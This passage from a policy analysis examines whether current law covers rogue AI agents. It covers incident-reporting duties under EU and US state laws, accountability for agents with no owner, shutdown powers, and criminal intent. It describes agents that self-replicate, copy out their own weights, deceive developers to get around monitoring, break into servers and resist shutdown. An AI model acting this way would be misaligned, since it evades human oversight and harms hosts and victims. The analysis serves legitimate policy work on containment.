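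The researchers compare the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but do not threaten civilisation. An agent with its own capable weights would worry them more. They suggest that hosts, model providers and payment companies each plan how to recognise and block a spreading agent, since it would be easiest to stop while there were few copies. They also want developers to test whether an agent can open and fund a hosting account, keep itself running for a week and make further copies, and how often it tries without being told. AISI's RepliBench already considers agents that spread without taking their weights with them.

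The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered this case even if BIS had completed it, because it applied to services on which customers can run their own software, not to companies that only answer requests to their own models. Lawmakers could extend identity checks to model providers, but the Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad requirements of this kind. It argues that companies can't easily separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, that close scrutiny would drive honest researchers away, and that governments should first try heavier penalties, better enforcement and stronger security. Heavier penalties would do little about an agent with no owner to punish. A check for rogue agents could also be simpler than the ones Cato opposes, because the provider would only need to know that a real person is responsible for the account, not what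 that person is working on. Cato's privacy concern would remain, though, because every honest customer would lose some anonymity so that providers could catch what may be very few agents.

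## Who is responsible for a rogue AI agent under current law

An identity check is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on the result. Several governments now have laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a designated office, but none of these laws appears to make that office responsible for finding a rogue AI agent and shutting it down.

### Four reporting laws

Two of the four main laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, are in force in December 2026. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Nolan gives time limits of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, which come from the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The code also allows five days for a serious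 cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

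New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. The law firm Davis Polk says the reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, developers will also have 72 hours to report, or 24 in urgent cases, and will report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

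Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that these state laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in the three states can use, which means practically every major one in the world.

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Who receives reports | Usual time limit | Must a developer report an escape that hurts nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
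| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Probably, under the code, if the model copied out its weights |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Apparently as in California |
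| Illinois SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Apparently as in California |

### An agent that injures nobody

In California, a developer that loses control of a frontier model or has its weights stolen must report the incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the law reserves that term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An escaped agent that stole $900 million without hurting anyone would meet none of these conditions.

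One clause in SB 53 applies even if no one is injured. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause could cover how an agent escaped, but it is poorly suited to an agent running on an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control or monitor downloaded copies.

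New York and Illinois seem to have copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. The Illinois General Assembly's official text puts the same condition, death or bodily injury, on the theft of weights. An encyclopedia article on New York's law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53.

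New York's original version was broader. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the events a developer might have to report included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." That describes a rogue agent fairly well, but the event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. The official text from the New York State Senate repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one.

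The EU's rules come closest to covering a harmless escape. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A quiet agent may cause none of these. But the code of practice lists a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach that developers should report within five days. A developer that follows the code would probably have to report an agent that escaped with its weights, even if nobody was hurt. Developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then comply with the Act in another way.

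The agents on DseWiki injured nobody. OpenAI did report them to the Commission, but this doesn't show that the law required it to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events. He is probably right about the wiki. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to being covered, because the state laws mention cyberattacks without human supervision, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

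High reporting thresholds may help an emergency office notice the dangerous cases, which it might overlook if it had to read about every agent that exceeded its instructions. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. But with a high threshold, nobody has to tell the office about a series of harmless escapes until one of them hurts somebody. A lower threshold might still produce a manageable number of reports. Manifold Security's ledger listed only 59 public incidents by the end of October, although a legal duty to report would presumably reveal more.

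### An agent with no known developer

All four laws place the duty to report on the model's developer. They don't require a hosting company to tell anyone if it finds a rogue agent on one of its servers, or a website owner to do so if the agent bothers them. If the agent uses a frontier model, the model's developer must report a qualifying incident once it discovers one, but it may never find out what a downloaded copy is doing.

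Many agents would not use a frontier model. Training the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would take about a quarter of the computing power at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk, and about one fortieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

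Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from frontier developers, but it doesn't have to review those from the public. A volunteer who reported a rogue agent they had traced would therefore have no right to a response.

Other parts of the AI Act rely on distinguishing the provider, who develops an AI system, from the deployer, who puts it to use. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) argues that this division can't settle who is accountable when the deployer is an autonomous agent, which has no legal standing. The paper also examined the rules of six open-source projects after the MJ Rathbun incident. Only two, LLVM and matplotlib, explicitly addressed contributions from autonomous agents. Matplotlib could reject the agent's code under its existing policy, and a policy like this at least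 lets a project protect itself without finding out who owns the agent. SymPy had no such rule, and a proposal to add one had failed by May.

Some legal scholars want to make ownership traceable in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering AI agents, because otherwise there may be no record of the responsible person once an agent has finished acting. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man whose AI assistant improves his home internet connection by sending out a swarm of agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Several companies' agents took part, some no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

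Arbel and his co-authors propose that agents act through a new kind of company, run by AI but owned by identifiable people. Each official act would need a digital certificate tied to that company. A rogue agent would have no reason to join the scheme, and Arbel and his co-authors seem to recognise this, since they argue that voluntary adoption would be insufficient. Registration would hinder a rogue agent only if hosting and payment companies refused to deal with unregistered agents, and it would then work much like an identity check for cloud customers.

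### Receiving a report and ordering a shutdown

California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also publish an annual summary of the reports without company names. SB 53 doesn't let the office order a developer or host to switch anything off. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. In the Medicare case, the Australian government reportedly heard about an agent's access after 84 days.

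New York and Illinois give their agencies and attorneys general some power to enforce the rules against developers. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These measures could stop an agent that pays the provider for access to the model, but not one that runs a downloaded copy.

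*Law at the Speed of AI* cites US Executive Order 14409, which states that its section on new AI models does not authorise mandatory licensing of those models. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to do what, and recommended building up the government's ability to detect AI risks, adapt its policies and respond to incidents.

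National cyber agencies mostly give advice and help victims. The American agency CISA can issue emergency directives, but these bind federal civilian agencies, not private hosting companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has no general power to make a company disconnect a customer. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to give an early warning of a significant cybersecurity incident within 24 hours. But it defines an incident as something that compromises data or services, which excludes an agent that pays for its hosting and leaves the host's systems alone.

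The police have more power to act than any of these bodies. They can seize servers, as Dutch police did with several bulletproof hosts. In the United States, they can also ask a judge for a warrant to access hacked computers remotely. In April 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete intruders' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers. Police generally need evidence of a crime before they can do either.

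This may eventually change. In autumn 2026, President Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Such a body could bring agencies together, but an appointment doesn't create a legal power to shut down a private company's customer, which would normally require a statute.

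The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could speed up a request about a server in the other country. Each government would still have to use its own laws to switch the server off, and it might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model.

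*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, uses the term "absence of convening authority" for the lack of anyone able to enforce a shutdown everywhere. Without such an authority, nobody can require agents on shared public infrastructure to carry an identity, and rules apply only to those who volunteer to follow them.

Parts of a joint response already exist. Stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, software registries withdraw dangerous packages, and computer emergency response teams share warnings. But the companies that would have to stop a spreading agent together have no forum for agreeing to do so, and it is unclear what would protect a company from legal claims if it interrupted honest customers' services. The Gradient Institute's paper analyses risks rather than statutes, so it is better evidence of a coordination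 problem than of what police in any particular country are allowed to do.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that countries give a regulator the power to order emergency shutdowns across sectors, and that they prepare ways to isolate parts of a network and control the allocation of computing power in an emergency. It also recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident. One of its classes is the "nuisance rogue", an agent that may resist shutdown but is too weak to be hard to contain. The most drastic measures, such as denying an agent computing power through a coordinated international response, are for the gravest class. Even a country that adopted the whole framework would therefore probably leave a quiet agent for ordinary hosts and police to handle.

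### Computer crime when nobody intended it

If an AI agent breaks into a computer, it may be unclear whether any person has committed a crime, because the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires the defendant to have acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses how this requirement would apply to people who use AI agents, and reports that no court has yet decided a criminal case of this kind.

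A person who tells an agent to break into a computer is in much the same legal position as someone who uses any other hacking tool. Liability is harder to judge when the instructions are vague. Prosecutors might argue that the break-in was a foreseeable result of giving a broad task to an agent with known hacking skills, or that the user deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. Courts can treat such deliberate avoidance, known as willful blindness, as knowledge. Prosecutors would find criminal intent much harder to prove if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected the break-in, though earlier warnings about the same agent would weaken that defence.

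A rogue agent usually belongs in the last group, unless somebody released it on purpose. Other countries' laws are unlikely to differ much on this point, because dozens of countries have joined the Convention on Cybercrime, whose members must make intentional unauthorised access a crime.

Liability is harder to escape under civil law. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, because its browsing agent kept entering Amazon customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. The customers had given the agent their passwords. A court granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. It applied the ordinary rules on computer access even though an agent had done the browsing. California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The ruling and the California law help only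 victims who can find the company behind the agent.

A June 2026 executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritize enforcing existing cybercrime laws against break-ins by AI, including autonomous agents. The order might lead prosecutors to open more cases, but it didn't change the requirement of intent, and Alston & Bird point out that it created no new offence.

### Whether existing cyber teams are enough

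The contrary view is that rogue AI agents don't require a dedicated authority. To the owner of a hacked server, an attack by an agent looks like any other intrusion. The owner can disconnect the machine, change the passwords, fix the flaw and call the national response team without knowing whether a person or a program was responsible. Police can also open an investigation before they know who did it, so the difficulty of proving intent might not slow the early response. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July attack before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

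This argument is strong when an agent breaks into computers, and the approach also avoids the delay of setting up a new agency. The argument is less convincing for other agents, such as one that rents its server and earns its money honestly, because response teams would have no intrusion to respond to. Even after a break-in, a company that had cleaned its own server would have little reason to look for copies of the agent elsewhere, and investigators might close the case if they found no suspect.

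In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly not enough, especially if an AI system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, which works poorly for open-weight models that anyone can run and modify. The researchers wanted governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting and keep better track of computing power.

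The state laws have since made some of the proposed reporting mandatory. In November 2025, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observed that SB 53, the EU code and a US Senate bill all used the phrase "loss of control", but that there was still no shared, practical understanding of what it meant.

RAND's crisis exercises are also relevant to whether cyber teams would be enough. Smith and colleagues report that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. An officer who mistook an agent's attack for China's could therefore make the crisis much worse. Participants wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, but many noted that most people with those skills work for AI companies, so the government might need the companies' help.

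*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) draws on large cyberattacks to argue for a designated coordinating authority. It proposes treating attacks above a certain level of harm as disasters, with agreed rules for preserving evidence and sharing it among AI companies, cloud providers and regulators. This could have sped up the response to the Hugging Face incident, where several organisations each held part of the evidence. But an authority that takes over only above a threshold would again leave out an agent that keeps its harm below that level. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets its threshold at the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

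International proposals also depend on someone noticing an incident first. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its criteria on ten incidents. One that met them was a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that had fed propaganda into AI models' training data. The network was exposed by intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors rather than by monitoring of AI systems. Outside researchers similarly helped find the agents on DseWiki.

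### One agent in three countries

Suppose an agent without an owner rents a server from a Dutch company. It runs a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model made in California and advertises its writing services on a Canadian gardening forum, where it posts 200 messages a week under different names. The moderator is annoyed, but the agent has not broken into anything or cheated anyone. The table compares what each party could do now with what it could do if the agent later broke into the forum's server.

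| Who | While the agent only posts messages | If it breaks into the forum |
|---|---|---|
| The forum in Canada | Delete the posts, block the address and complain to the host | The same, and call the police and the national cyber centre |
| The host in the Netherlands | Close the account, if its contract allows | The same, but it risks liability if it knows and does nothing |
| Dutch police | Probably nothing | Investigate and seize the server, perhaps at Canada's request |
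| The developer in California | Help to identify the model | The same |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Read the moderator's report, if it chooses | The same |
| The EU's AI Office | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The moderator would probably start by blocking the server's address, which would protect the forum until the agent used another one. Complaining to the host might do more, since the host could close the account for breaking its spam rules, but nobody could easily force it to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to accept notices about illegal content, and a host that knows of illegal activity and ignores it can lose its protection from liability. A host doesn't face the same risk for ignoring posts that are annoying but lawful.

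If the moderator recognised the model, he might write to its developer. The developer couldn't switch off a copy that somebody else had downloaded, and it would have no duty to report the agent, because the model is far too small to count as a frontier model under SB 53. California's emergency office has no authority over a Dutch server. The AI Office oversees developers' conduct, not what a hosting company's customers run, and the model is also below the size at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

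A break-in would give the police an ordinary reason to act. Canada and the Netherlands both belong to the Convention on Cybercrime, whose members run 24-hour contact points and can ask each other to preserve data. Dutch police could then seize the server, although they would have other requests to handle, and one hacked gardening forum is a minor case. They might also find that nobody had intended the crime, but the lack of a suspect would matter less once the server was offline.

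If the agent instead paid the Californian company for access to a larger model, that company could close the agent's account within minutes of confirming the complaint, without help from the host or the police. The agent would lose its model but might keep its server and money, and it could look for another provider. Under current rules, no one in the three countries would be required to warn the next provider or check whether the agent had copies elsewhere.
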